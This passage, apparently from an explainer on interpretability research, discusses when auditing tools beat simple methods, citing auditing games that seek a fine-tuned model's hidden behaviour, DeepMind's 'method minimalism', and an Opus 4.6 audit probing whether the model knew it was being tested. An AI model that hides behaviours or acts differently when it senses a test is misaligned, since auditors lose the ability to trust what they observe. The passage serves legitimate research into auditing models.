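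Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can suggest useful hypotheses in other kinds of work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual when nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to explain, or looking for the hidden behaviour of a fine-tuned model, as in the auditing games. They don't include a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, because auditors already suspect it when they start.

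### Google DeepMind's case for simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and have results that can be checked. CHIVE and the auditing games provide tasks of this kind.

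The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing something more complex only after those have failed. Steering and probing use a model's internal activations, so the advice doesn't favour black-box methods. Under this approach, researchers who use a complicated tool should show that a simpler one would not have been enough.

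One reader objected in a comment on the post that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs would prove useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its later effects, and requiring research to produce useful results within ten years might rule out such discoveries. This is a serious argument for continuing to study how models work, but it is less relevant to an auditor who has to decide whether to believe a particular description of a particular model.

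In the Opus 4.6 audit, following the team's advice would have meant asking another model for likely causes, editing the prompts, and asking Opus whether it thought it was being tested. The NLA's contribution would then be any findings that these steps had not produced.
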